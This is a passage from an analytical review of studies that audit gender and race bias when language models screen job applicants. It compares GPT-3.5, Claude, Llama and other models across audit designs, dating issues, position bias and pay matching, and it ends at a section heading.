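Gao and colleagues do not state which version of GPT-3.5-turbo they tested. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March and June 2023 versions in September 2024, and the panel includes models from as late as April 2026. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the early 2024 version, unless they scored GPT-3.5-turbo long before the other models or requested the November 2023 version by name. If they did test the early 2024 version, OpenAI released the only model that penalised women, and less than three months later Anthropic released the one that favoured them most. The contrast would then be between two companies rather than two generations.

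A single date also doesn't distinguish a model's pretraining from its later training. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives September 2021 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so the early 2024 version combined old text with more recent adjustments, and "2023 model" describes neither well. The result will also be difficult to check because OpenAI scheduled both the model name and the version it refers to for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

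The other dating problem is that Gao and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 as an October 2024 release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model is from October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the release date as 15 October 2025, which the table above uses. The wrong year is most likely a typo. It is less likely that the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic announced in October 2024, and mislabelled it. The fall from +5.80 to +0.41 took nineteen months if the year is a typo, or seven if the model was mislabelled.

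With the date corrected, the newer models' gaps shrink over time. The average is +2.3 points for the four models from 2024, +0.8 for the four from 2025 and +0.3 for the four from 2026. But much of this decline comes from Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1. Without them, the averages are +1.1, +0.4 and +0.3. The mix of developers also changes from year to year, and models released in the same month can differ considerably. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-oss-120b both date from August 2025, with gaps of +2.12 and +0.68.

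Outside hiring, release date seems to predict gender bias even less well. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compared how ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 attributed gender-stereotyped phrases to male or female writers. Two models attributed masculine phrases to women more often than feminine phrases to men, and three did the opposite.

### Size and tier

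Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, so the newer model is also almost nine times as large. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues treat the difference between the two as evidence that alignment, the training meant to make models behave as developers intend, changed between releases. In discussing the race results, they suggest instead that the effect of alignment may depend on model size. One comparison of an older small model with a newer large one can't support both readings. Testing the two versions at the same size would remove the problem.

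The GPT sequence is a fairer comparison in one respect. OpenAI has recommended GPT-4o-mini as the replacement for GPT-3.5 Turbo since July 2024, so the two served the same customers. But OpenAI has not published the size of either, and GPT-4o-mini is more capable, so it may rely more on the profile and less on the name.

Both Claude models belong to Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, fast models, but what counts as small has changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* puts the newer model's coding performance close to that of Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-tier model that had been state of the art five months earlier. The programmer Simon Willison notes that it was the first Haiku able to reason before answering, and its price is four times that of Claude 3 Haiku. The newer model's narrower gender gap could come from less biased training, greater ability or both.

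Size alone does not explain the pattern. Qwen3.5-397B has a gap of +0.63, close to the +0.84 of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a fiftieth of its size. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, has a smaller gap than either. But these models come from different developers, so size could still have an effect within a family.

### Did alignment cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues propose that base models absorb a preference for White men from their training text, that early alignment overcorrected for it, and that better alignment later brought models closer to neutral. This account fits the GPT sequence and would explain why so many developers' models lean the same way. But the audit included no base models, so it could not test whether they prefer White men. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona test the idea directly by comparing ten models before and after post-training.

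The strongest indirect evidence Gao and colleagues offer is a positive correlation between the race and gender gaps, which they consider consistent with a common mechanism. If one alignment method pushed models towards both Black and female candidates, the models with the largest preference for Black names should also have the largest preference for women.

Their tables give that idea little support. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.31, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. It falls to -0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that favoured both White and male candidates. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no detectable race gap, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women. Alignment may still have caused both shifts, but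 if so, it affected race and gender by different amounts in different models.

Changes in the pretraining text could also have caused the reversal, and nothing in the audit favours one explanation over the other.

### Models released after April 2026

No published audit extends this series of gender callback gaps to models released after April 2026. The closest is Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. One was GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* in June 2026 and now recommends as the replacement for GPT-3.5-turbo. Another, Qwen3.5-397B, was also in Gao and colleagues' panel.

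For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 different names on each of 12 invented resumes. They asked the models for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons by race or gender across the three fields, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Their results are compatible with the narrowing in the GPT and Claude families.

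Vohra and Ravikiran don't show that the gender gap has closed, however. They report no separate callback gap for women. For race, their yes-or-no test could reliably detect a hiring gap of about half a point, and if the same holds for gender, it could have missed one as small as Claude Haiku 4.5's. A greater concern is that they used only 12 resumes, which may include very few borderline cases in which a name could change the verdict. The standard error for the race gap is just 0.17 points, even with only 480 decisions per model, which suggests that the names hardly ever changed a verdict. That could mean the models ignored the names, or that nearly every resume was clearly good or clearly bad. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 profiles gave each model many more borderline cases.

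Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used four models to score resumes for 14 jobs in India, with 400 first names from five ethnic groups. They found 29 significant differences between groups defined by ethnicity and gender, all in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Nemotron's median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's resume was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. These names differ in both ethnicity and gender, so the example can't show how much of the difference is due to gender. GPT-oss-120b, which favoured women by 0.68 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, was among the three models with no significant differences. The two results need not conflict, since Roy and colleagues gave the models full job descriptions and asked for scores out of 100, and a small shift is harder to detect with fewer resumes.

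Recent evidence from outside hiring also suggests that a slight preference for women persists. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", which are built to return quick structured answers for other software to act on. The questions concerned matters such as loans, transplants and visas, and only the person's stated age, race and gender varied. Five of the six were significantly more likely to give a woman the favourable answer, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). GPT-4o-mini's gap in Gao and colleagues' audit works out at about 0.08 on the same scale, although that figure comes from final verdicts and Havinga's come from the probabilities behind the models' answers. At least one of the six, TypeSafe's Jev, came out in September 2026, so a small preference for women is not confined to the models of 2024 and 2025.

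## Conflicting audits of GPT-3.5 and other early models

A gender gap can only have reversed if older models penalised women. So far the evidence that they did comes mainly from GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a gap of -1.92 points in Gao and colleagues' audit but coefficients of zero in Iso and colleagues'. At least seven other teams tested GPT-3.5 for hiring bias. Four found that it favoured women, two found no gap, and one found a penalty that could be due to chance. Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these audits, so the results help show how the gap developed but are weak evidence about screeners in use today.

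### Audits in which GPT-3.5 favoured women

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these audits, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They downloaded 25,000 real resumes for 20 entry-level jobs and randomly combined their work histories, schooling and skills into about 361,000 fictitious ones. Each fictitious resume got a name typical of a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. Because the resumes were not matched in pairs, the comparison relies on the large sample to balance qualifications across the groups. GPT-3.5 scored each resume from 0 to 100 and gave women 0.45 points more than men on average.

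The gender gap depended heavily on race. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Black women therefore scored 0.68 points higher than Black men, whose low scores account for much of the average gender gap.

An and colleagues also calculated what would happen if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Their figures imply a gap of +1.4 percentage points among White applicants and +3.1 among Black applicants. The average, about +2.3 points, is slightly larger than the penalty that Gao and colleagues found and has the opposite sign. Yet both audits used entry-level American jobs, Black and White names, and a prompt that gave the job's title but not its requirements.

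The 2025 version of the study, published in *PNAS Nexus*, added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) signalled gender with an explicit label instead of names. It used 300 real resumes, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, with anything that hinted at gender removed. Each resume had three versions, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5's gender gap was +0.35 points in healthcare, +0.32 in finance and +0.21 in construction. GPT-4o's was +0.38, +0.30 and +0.33 respectively.

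These were the only two models with a significant gap in all three industries, at a threshold of p < 0.0005 that corrected for about a hundred tests. Five others, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, had a significant gap in one or two industries, always in women's favour. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two Llama 3 models had none.

Compared with resume versions that had no gender line, GPT-3.5 mainly scored men lower, while GPT-4o mainly scored women higher. Averaged over the three industries, GPT-3.5 scored men 0.30 points below the unlabelled resume and women almost level with it. GPT-4o scored women 0.45 points above the unlabelled resume and men 0.12 points above it.

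*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of the study of teaching jobs mentioned above. It used 801 real applications to a Texas school district, each with a resume and a transcript of a recorded interview. The researchers changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight models rated these versions from 1 to 5, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Anthropic models from 2023, Claude 2 and Claude Instant. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men.

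Gaebler and colleagues' published study covers eleven models. Its *Supplemental Material* reports that the resulting hiring rates differ by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cut-offs. Human recruiters might show a similar gap for these jobs. Women made up 67% of the applicants, and Galos and Coppock's fitted line gives a gap of +2.4 points for an occupation with that share of women. Gaebler and colleagues say that a 2023 study of Claude 2 by Tamkin and colleagues found similar disparities.

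Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models directly whether they would hire a candidate. The paper comes from a 2024 master's thesis and covers models from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers combined 120 real resumes from 24 fields with 50 common first names. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men, in relative terms, to get a yes.

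With gendered names and the plainest prompt, the preference was statistically significant in only two of six models, Llama 2 13B (p < 0.00000001) and GPT-3.5 (p = 0.012). The GPT-3.5 result would not be significant after correcting for testing six models. The researchers' list of versions gives the same 13-billion-parameter model for both Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. This is probably a mistake, since the two produced very different results, but it leaves some doubt about which model the 70B figures describe.

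### Audits that found no gap or a slight penalty

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, came closest to confirming a penalty for women. They wrote 32 different names on one resume for each of ten occupations and had GPT-3.5 score every combination 50 times on each of three questions. When they asked how likely the model would be to interview the candidate, women scored 0.28 points lower than men on a 100-point scale (p = 0.052). They report no significant effect of gender on the other two questions, which asked for an overall rating and the likelihood of hiring.

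The audit also had few distinct cases. Repeating a prompt 50 times shows how much the model's answers vary but adds no new resumes or names. Armstrong and colleagues report that women scored lower than men in most conditions and higher only on the hiring question in majority-women occupations. With one resume per occupation, it is hard to tell whether that reflects the job or the particular resume. Wang and colleagues later summarised the study as finding that GPT-3.5 favoured men's names, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

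According to Armstrong and colleagues, Lippens's audit of GPT-3.5 with Flemish vacancies found no overall gender gap, although the effect of gender varied with ethnicity. They suggest that the labour market or the language of the prompt might explain why their results differed. Neither study tested this by running the same applications in both languages.

Accounts of the remaining audit, by Veldanda and colleagues (2023), conflict. Wang and colleagues write that it found no detectable gender or race bias when GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude classified real resumes, but Gaebler and colleagues cite it among studies with disparities opposite to their own. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes an audit of GPT-3.5 that found no gender or race bias but found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. This is probably the same audit, which would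 support Wang and colleagues' account.

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 only, and identifies the version by its release date where the researchers named it.

| Study | Version of GPT-3.5 | Resumes and signal of gender | Response | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Not named | 361,000 constructed; names | Score, 0–100 | +0.45 |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2023 | 300 real; gender label | Score, 0–10 | +0.29 on average |
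| Gaebler and colleagues | January 2024 | 801 real applications; names and pronouns | Rating, 1–5 | Positive |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | January 2024 | 120 real; names | Yes or no | Positive (p = 0.012) |
| Armstrong and colleagues | November 2023 | 10 edited samples; names | Score, 1–100 | -0.28 (p = 0.052) |
| Lippens | GPT-3.5 | CVs for 1,920 vacancies; names | Score, 1–100 | None found |
| Veldanda and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Real resumes | Classification | None found |

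The scores are not directly comparable, but dividing each gap by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison. Wang and colleagues' gap is 2.9% of the scale, An and colleagues' is 0.45%, and Armstrong and colleagues' penalty is under 0.3%. The audits that used names and a scale of about 100 points disagree over differences of less than half a point.

### Different versions under one name

The audits may conflict because the researchers tested different snapshots, the fixed versions that OpenAI released under the GPT-3.5-turbo name, and these snapshots differed in how they treated women.

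But audits of the same snapshot also disagree. Armstrong et al. found that the November 2023 version slightly penalised women on one question, while Wang et al. found that it clearly preferred them in all three industries. Gaebler et al. and Gerszberg et al. found that the January 2024 version favoured women. Gao et al. probably used that version too, but found that it penalised women.

Audits of the June 2023 version also conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions one resume-screening study that found extensive gender and racial biases in that version and another that found neither.

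Differences between snapshots therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results. They could still contribute, because none of these audits ran the same test on two versions of GPT-3.5. An and colleagues' result is particularly hard to match to a snapshot because they did not name the version they tested.

### What names signal besides gender

Wang and colleagues avoided names because names can suggest other traits. They argue that a model might mark down "Tyrone" partly because of associations with poverty, and that different choices of names might explain why earlier studies disagreed. They did not test this by also running their resumes with names.

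Gaebler and colleagues tested whether particular names affected their results. They had used 20 names for each combination of race and gender, and they reanalysed their results with a separate adjustment for each name so that a few names with unusually high or low scores could not create an apparent gender gap. They report that the effects of particular names were small and that the gender gap hardly changed, so an unlucky choice of names is unlikely to explain their result. However, the test could not detect an association shared by all the women's names, such as a younger age.

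Gerszberg and colleagues' other experiment deals with that problem. They added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" to 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey. Because each name appeared with every set of pronouns, its other associations were the same for men and women. The models still tended to rate women as more qualified than men, so the preference for women in these ratings doesn't depend on gendered names. The difference was larger than it was with gendered names.

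An explicit label may also have a stronger effect than a name, though this is a conjecture. It would help explain why Wang and colleagues' gap for GPT-3.5 was more than six times An and colleagues' as a share of the scale, and why Wang and colleagues found a gap of about a third of a point in GPT-4o while Iso and colleagues found none on nearly the same scale. But the studies also used different resumes and prompts, and Gerszberg and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 suggest the opposite. On their hiring question, the differences between groups were significant with gendered names but not with pronouns (p = 0.26).

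Armstrong and colleagues planned to use "anonymous" and "anonymized" in place of a name as neutral baselines, but GPT-3.5 scored the two quite differently, and they dropped both from the analysis. When a model's scores are this sensitive to wording, an audit can easily find small gender gaps that would not appear with a different set of names.

An and colleagues found a larger preference for women among applicants from California and New York than among those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may associate the first two states with Democratic politics, but they treat this as tentative because the data cover only five states. The gap favoured women in both groups of states, so location does not explain a penalty against women.

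### Short and full resumes

Most of the other audits used fuller resumes than Gao and colleagues' short profiles, and having less information could make gender matter more. In what economists call statistical discrimination, an employer uses a person's group to guess at qualifications that the application doesn't mention. If a model does this, its gender gap should shrink as the resume gets longer.

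Wang and colleagues tested this directly by keeping about 10%, 40% or 60% of each resume, chosen at random, and comparing the results with the full version. They ranked the male, female and unlabelled versions of each resume from 1 (best) to 3 by score, and subtracted the woman's rank from the man's. A positive difference favours women. They then fitted the equation

D = α + β log(I)

where D is the difference in rank, I is the number of words, and α is a constant that can vary between resumes. If β is zero, the gap is the same at every length.

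For GPT-3.5, β was 0.0145, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.51). Taken at face value, this estimate means that making a resume ten times as long widens the gap by 0.03 ranks, which is small compared with the 0.34 ranks by which GPT-3.5 favoured women on full resumes. Shortening the resumes therefore did not produce a penalty for women.

Resume length did affect the results for some other models. Claude 3 Sonnet's preference for women was larger on shorter resumes. Llama 3 8B's was smaller, and its fitted line crosses into a penalty for women below about 75 words. GPT-4o's preference also seemed to shrink on shorter resumes (p = 0.0012), but Wang and colleagues count it among the unaffected models because the p-value was above their threshold of 0.0005.

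Two other studies varied how much information GPT-3.5 received. Gaebler and colleagues removed the interview transcripts, leaving only the resumes, and women still scored higher. An and colleagues' results also held when they added a real job posting to a prompt that had contained only the job title. A lack of detail is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's penalty in Gao and colleagues' audit, although nobody has tested those profiles at different lengths.

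### Scores, decisions and salaries

The type of answer requested can't by itself explain the conflict between the audits. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, while most of the audits that found a preference for women asked for a score. But Gerszberg and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for a yes or no and found that it favoured women.

The number of candidates the model approves might matter more. Gerszberg and colleagues told the model that places were limited. Gao and colleagues did not, and GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of candidates, so its penalty for women arose among the few it rejected. Only about 35% of candidates passed An and colleagues' cut-off of 80. GPT-3.5 might have favoured women when choosing the best candidates but penalised them when rejecting the worst. If so, a stricter instruction could have reduced or reversed the penalty in Gao and colleagues' audit.

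This explanation is also untested. An and colleagues applied cut-offs from 60 to 85, but only to scores the model had already given. A proper test would be to tell the same snapshot to advance different shares of the same applicants.

Changing the question can reverse the direction of a gap. Besides the hiring question, Gerszberg and colleagues asked each model what annual pay it would offer. On average, every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less than men. GPT-3.5 was more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. The researchers asked each question separately, so the model's hiring decision could not have influenced its pay offer.

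The overall pay gap was small. Across all industries, the models offered women at least 97 cents for every dollar they offered men, whereas American women in full-time work earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2024. The largest gap in any one field was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents to the dollar when prompted to uphold diversity and fairness.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, also found that GPT-4 and other models gave advice that disadvantaged women when asked about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. A model may have learned typical salaries and prices from its training text, including how they differ between men and women, while later training discouraged it from rating women as less able. Neither study tested this explanation.

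The clearest penalty for women in early resume screening came from text-embedding models. These convert text into lists of numbers instead of answering questions, and a program can compare the numbers to rank resumes by their similarity to a job description. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three such models. The University of Washington reports that they favoured women's names only 11% of the time. The other 89% may include comparisons with no clear winner, so men's names were not necessarily favoured in all of them.

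### Did older models penalise women?

These audits don't support the claim that chat models of 2023 and early 2024 generally penalised women. Only GPT-3.5 had a large and precisely measured penalty, and it favoured women in four other audits. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 significantly favoured women in healthcare and finance. Claude 2 and Claude Instant rated female teachers higher, and Llama 2 13B was more likely to hire women.

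Results for Mistral 7B are less consistent. Version 0.2 slightly penalised women in Iso and colleagues' study, but an instruction-tuned model of the same version rated women higher in Gaebler and colleagues' audit. Instruction tuning could explain the difference if Iso and colleagues used the base model, but so could differences in the jobs or prompts.

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, gives more consistent results than GPT-3.5. Three audits with different resumes and response forms all found that it favoured women overall. It had the largest preference for women in Gao and colleagues' audit, and it also favoured women in Gaebler and colleagues' teaching applications. In Wang and colleagues' audit, it gave women 0.36 points more in healthcare and 0.21 more in finance, but showed no significant gap in construction.

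The reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence of a change across a generation, because several developers' models already favoured women in 2023. Base models could still have penalised women. These audits tested the Claude, GPT and Llama 2 models only after post-training, so they do not show what gap existed before it.

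## Choosing between two candidates: 22 chatbots and six open models

Audits that show a model one application at a time mostly find small gender gaps. When researchers put a man and a woman in the same prompt and make the model pick one, the gaps are much larger, but studies disagree about which gender the models favour. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, reports that all 22 models he tested favoured women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested six smaller open models and concluded that most favour men.

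### Twenty-two models that favoured women

Rozado had 13 models write ten resumes and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For each job description, he took two resumes from the same profession, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and asked each model he tested which candidate was more suitable. He then repeated the request with the names swapped. The two resumes differed, so a model could have good reason to prefer one. But each resume had a man's name once and a woman's name once, and each gender came first once. A model that ignored names would therefore have chosen women exactly half the time, and so would a model that always chose the first candidate.

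The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid decisions, a gender gap of +13.8 points. In this design, the gap equals the share of pairs in which a model chose the woman both times minus the share in which it chose the man both times. The names therefore changed the choice in at least 13.8% of pairs.

The preference for women was statistically significant in every model, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, so its direction did not vary by family. Rozado gives no family averages to show which developers' models had the strongest preference. Women also led in all 70 professions, although the lead was not significant for carpenters. The lead tended to be larger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), much as it is among human recruiters.

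Rozado's 2025 preprint, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, found no significant correlation between model size, classed as large or small, and the gender gap. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed no consistent difference either. Both results are weak evidence of no effect, because with 22 models a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant. The study could have missed a moderate effect of size.

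Details besides gender also swayed the models. The table shows how often they chose the favoured candidate when the two differed on a given detail.

| What differed | Favoured candidate | Share | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered name | Woman | 56.9% | 13.8 |
| Gendered name and a line stating gender | Woman | 58.9% | 17.8 |
| Pronouns listed after the name, or not | The one with pronouns | 53.0% | 6.0 |
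| The label "Candidate A" or "Candidate B" | A | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Place in the prompt | The one listed first | 63.5% | 27.0 |

The order of the candidates mattered about twice as much as their gender. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leaned towards the second.

In the experiment with labels, Rozado first replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models chose the men 52.3% of the time, although nothing in the prompt revealed anyone's gender. The difference disappeared when he alternated the labels. Without that second run, the first result would have looked like a bias against women.

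### How 0.04 points can become a 14-point gap

When Rozado asked the same models to rate each resume separately from 1 to 10, the preference for women almost vanished. Women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, according to the preprint. That difference is about 0.4% of the scale, roughly the same proportion as the gap An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

The two results can come from the same preference. Imagine a model that adds 0.04 points to its estimate of every woman. If one candidate in a pair is clearly better, the addition changes nothing. If the two are within 0.04 points of each other, it puts the woman ahead every time. Suppose that the clear cases split evenly between men and women:

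| Near-equal pairs out of 100 | Women chosen | Men chosen | Gap in choices | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 14 | 57 | 43 | +14 | +0.04 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | +60 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | +100 | +0.04 |

The preference is the same size in every row, and changing only the number of near-ties moves the gap in choices from zero to the maximum. In the second row, about one pair in seven is a near-tie, which is enough to reproduce Rozado's result. His resumes probably included many close pairs, because he produced them all with similar prompts.

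A forced choice therefore measures how consistently a model favors one gender, but gives little information about how much stronger the other candidate would have to be to get chosen. The effect on most applicants would be small if an employer used the models to rate them separately, but it could be large if the employer used them to choose between two similar finalists.

Alternatively, a model may treat gender differently when it compares a man and a woman side by side. Rozado's results fit both explanations, and he used only closely matched resumes. Varying the difference in quality between the two candidates would help to distinguish the explanations, because a slight preference should stop mattering once one candidate is clearly better, while a stronger effect of the comparison might persist.

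One of his results for separate ratings also looks inconsistent. He reports a highly significant preference for women over all the models together (t = 16.14) but no significant difference in any single model after correction for multiple tests. If the 22 models contributed equal numbers of ratings, the combined result would require at least one model to have a t of 3.4 or more, which would still be significant after the correction. Both results could be correct if the tests of single models used less data.

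A follow-up, Rozado (2026), *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, suggests that the wording of the choice also matters. He asked 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. The models chose women 56.4% of the time for good outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 48.7% of the time for bad ones, such as a layoff or an eviction. Judging women to be slightly better candidates would not explain this pattern, because the models should then have spared women from layoffs about as often as they promoted them. The bias towards the first person listed was also much weaker or absent for bad outcomes.

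### Six models with no resumes to compare

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used 332,044 English-language job advertisements from an Indian government portal, and no resumes. For each advertisement, they told the model that two applicants, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", had the same skills and background, and asked it to choose one to call for an interview. The six models were instruction-tuned and had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

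In the main results, the prompt always listed Mr. X first. A separate check reversed the order. The average in the table is the mean of the shares from the two orders, which largely cancels position bias.

| Model | Women chosen, man listed first | Women chosen, woman listed first | Average | Refusals in main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% | about 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 0.25% |
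| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 5.88% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% | 0.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% | 1.51% |

The best-known figure from the study, Ministral's 1.4%, is almost entirely position bias. Ministral chose whichever applicant came first about 99% of the time, so it appears to reject nearly all women when the man is first and nearly all men when the order is reversed. In the original order, it chose the woman for only a few advertisements, most of which explicitly asked for a woman.

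Even in the original order, three of the six open models favoured women and three favoured men, although most tend to favour men according to the paper's abstract. Averaged over both orders, Granite, Llama 3 and Gemma favoured women, Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men, and Ministral was nearly even. Position bias was negligible only in Llama 3.1 and small in Qwen, so the two models that clearly favoured men also had the most stable results, and their penalty for women is real, at least on this task.

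### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Meta's two models are the same size, so they offer the study's closest comparison between generations. Across both candidate orders, Llama 3 chose women 86.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 chose them 41.1% of the time. The gender gap went from +72.7 points to -17.9. Gao and colleagues found the opposite change between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, from a penalty for women to a preference for them.

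Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi call Llama 3.1 the most balanced of the six, and its share is closer to half than Llama 3's. Unlike Llama 3, it also doesn't favour the applicant listed first. But an update that moves a model closer to equal treatment can still turn a preference for women into a penalty against them. The study can't show what caused the change, since Meta could have altered both the pretraining and the post-training between versions.

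Llama 3.1 also refused more often, giving no clear choice for 5.88% of advertisements, compared with 0.05% for Llama 3. The researchers suggest that it has stronger safeguards. A refusal is arguably the right answer on this task, because the applicants in the prompt differ only in their titles and order. The published shares exclude refusals, but this makes little difference here. If Llama 3.1 had chosen the woman every time it refused, women's share would still have been only 44.5%.

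The refusals depended on the personality assigned in the prompt. When the prompt described Llama 3.1 as selfish and distrustful, it refused 64% of the time, often on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. When it did choose, it picked the woman in 11% of cases, compared with 95% when the prompt described it as imaginative and adventurous. Neither description mentioned gender, so the share from a single prompt is not a reliable measure of how Llama 3.1 chooses in general.

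### Which jobs went to women

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also compared the advertised pay for jobs where a model chose the woman with the pay for jobs where it chose the man. These salaries came from the advertisements and not from the models, unlike the pay offers that Gerszberg and colleagues collected. Only 36% of the advertisements stated a salary.

The table gives the difference in log points, which are close to percentages when small. A negative number means the model matched women with lower-paid jobs. For the last column, the researchers ranked the advertisements by the probability the model gave to "Ms." and moved the cut-off until women received half of them.

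| Model | Pay gap in the model's own choices | Pay gap with women at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | +19.9 | -84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | -14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -4.1 | -9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | -16.0 | -9 |
| Llama 3 8B | +13.8 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | -22.7 | -65 |

Before the adjustment, three of the six models matched women with lower-paid jobs, two did the reverse and one showed no difference. After it, five of the six matched women with lower-paid jobs. The adjustment makes sense because a model that picks women for nearly every job has little room to sort them by pay. Gemma favoured women more than any other model, yet the jobs it was most likely to pick them for paid about 48% less than the rest.

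Ministral's figure of -84 log points, or about 57% less pay, is less reliable. Ministral was almost certain to choose the first applicant, so the ranking behind this figure depends on differences among probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Llama 3.1's pay gap arose because it chose women more often for jobs in lower-paid occupations, not because it avoided them for the better-paid jobs within an occupation. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Among advertisements with enough detail, the jobs for which it chose women paid 3 log points less than those for which it chose men. Within the same occupation and state, they paid 3.4 log points more. That difference fell to about zero after the researchers also accounted for features such as education, experience and whether the job was full-time.

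### Why the two studies disagree

The missing resumes probably explain why the shares in India were so extreme. Rozado's models had two different work histories to compare, and in most pairs the names did not determine the choice. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's prompt, every pair is a tie by design, as in the last row of the invented example, so even a slight, consistent lean can move a model's share most of the way to 0% or 100%. Gemma's 87% share in this task therefore does not mean that it prefers women more strongly than a model that chose them 57% of the time when it had two resumes to compare.

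The lack of resumes doesn't explain why Qwen and Llama 3.1 leaned towards men, since the same task produced large preferences for women in other models. Model size doesn't fully explain it either, because Rozado's panel also included small models, such as Mistral 7B and the same Gemma 2 9B that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used. Gemma, the only model known to be in both studies, favoured women in both, with and without resumes.

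Country may matter, because Indian advertisements could lead a model to expect a different mix of men and women in a job. About 2% of the advertisements explicitly asked for one gender, and the models usually complied. Llama 3.1 chose a man for 87% of the advertisements that asked for a man and a woman for 90% of those that asked for a woman. But these requests are too rare to account for the overall shares, and they favoured men and women about equally often. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested only Indian advertisements, so they can't show whether the country affected the results.

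Llama 3.1 8B gives the clearest sign that the task affects the direction of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that it advanced women slightly more often than men (+0.84 points) when it judged American applications one at a time. Here, choosing between two candidates, it picked men 59% of the time. The studies also differed in country, resumes and how they signalled gender, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It does show that a model can penalize women in a forced choice without penalizing them in ordinary screening. A simple next step would be to test Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen on the resumes from Rozado's study.

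### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored and ranked

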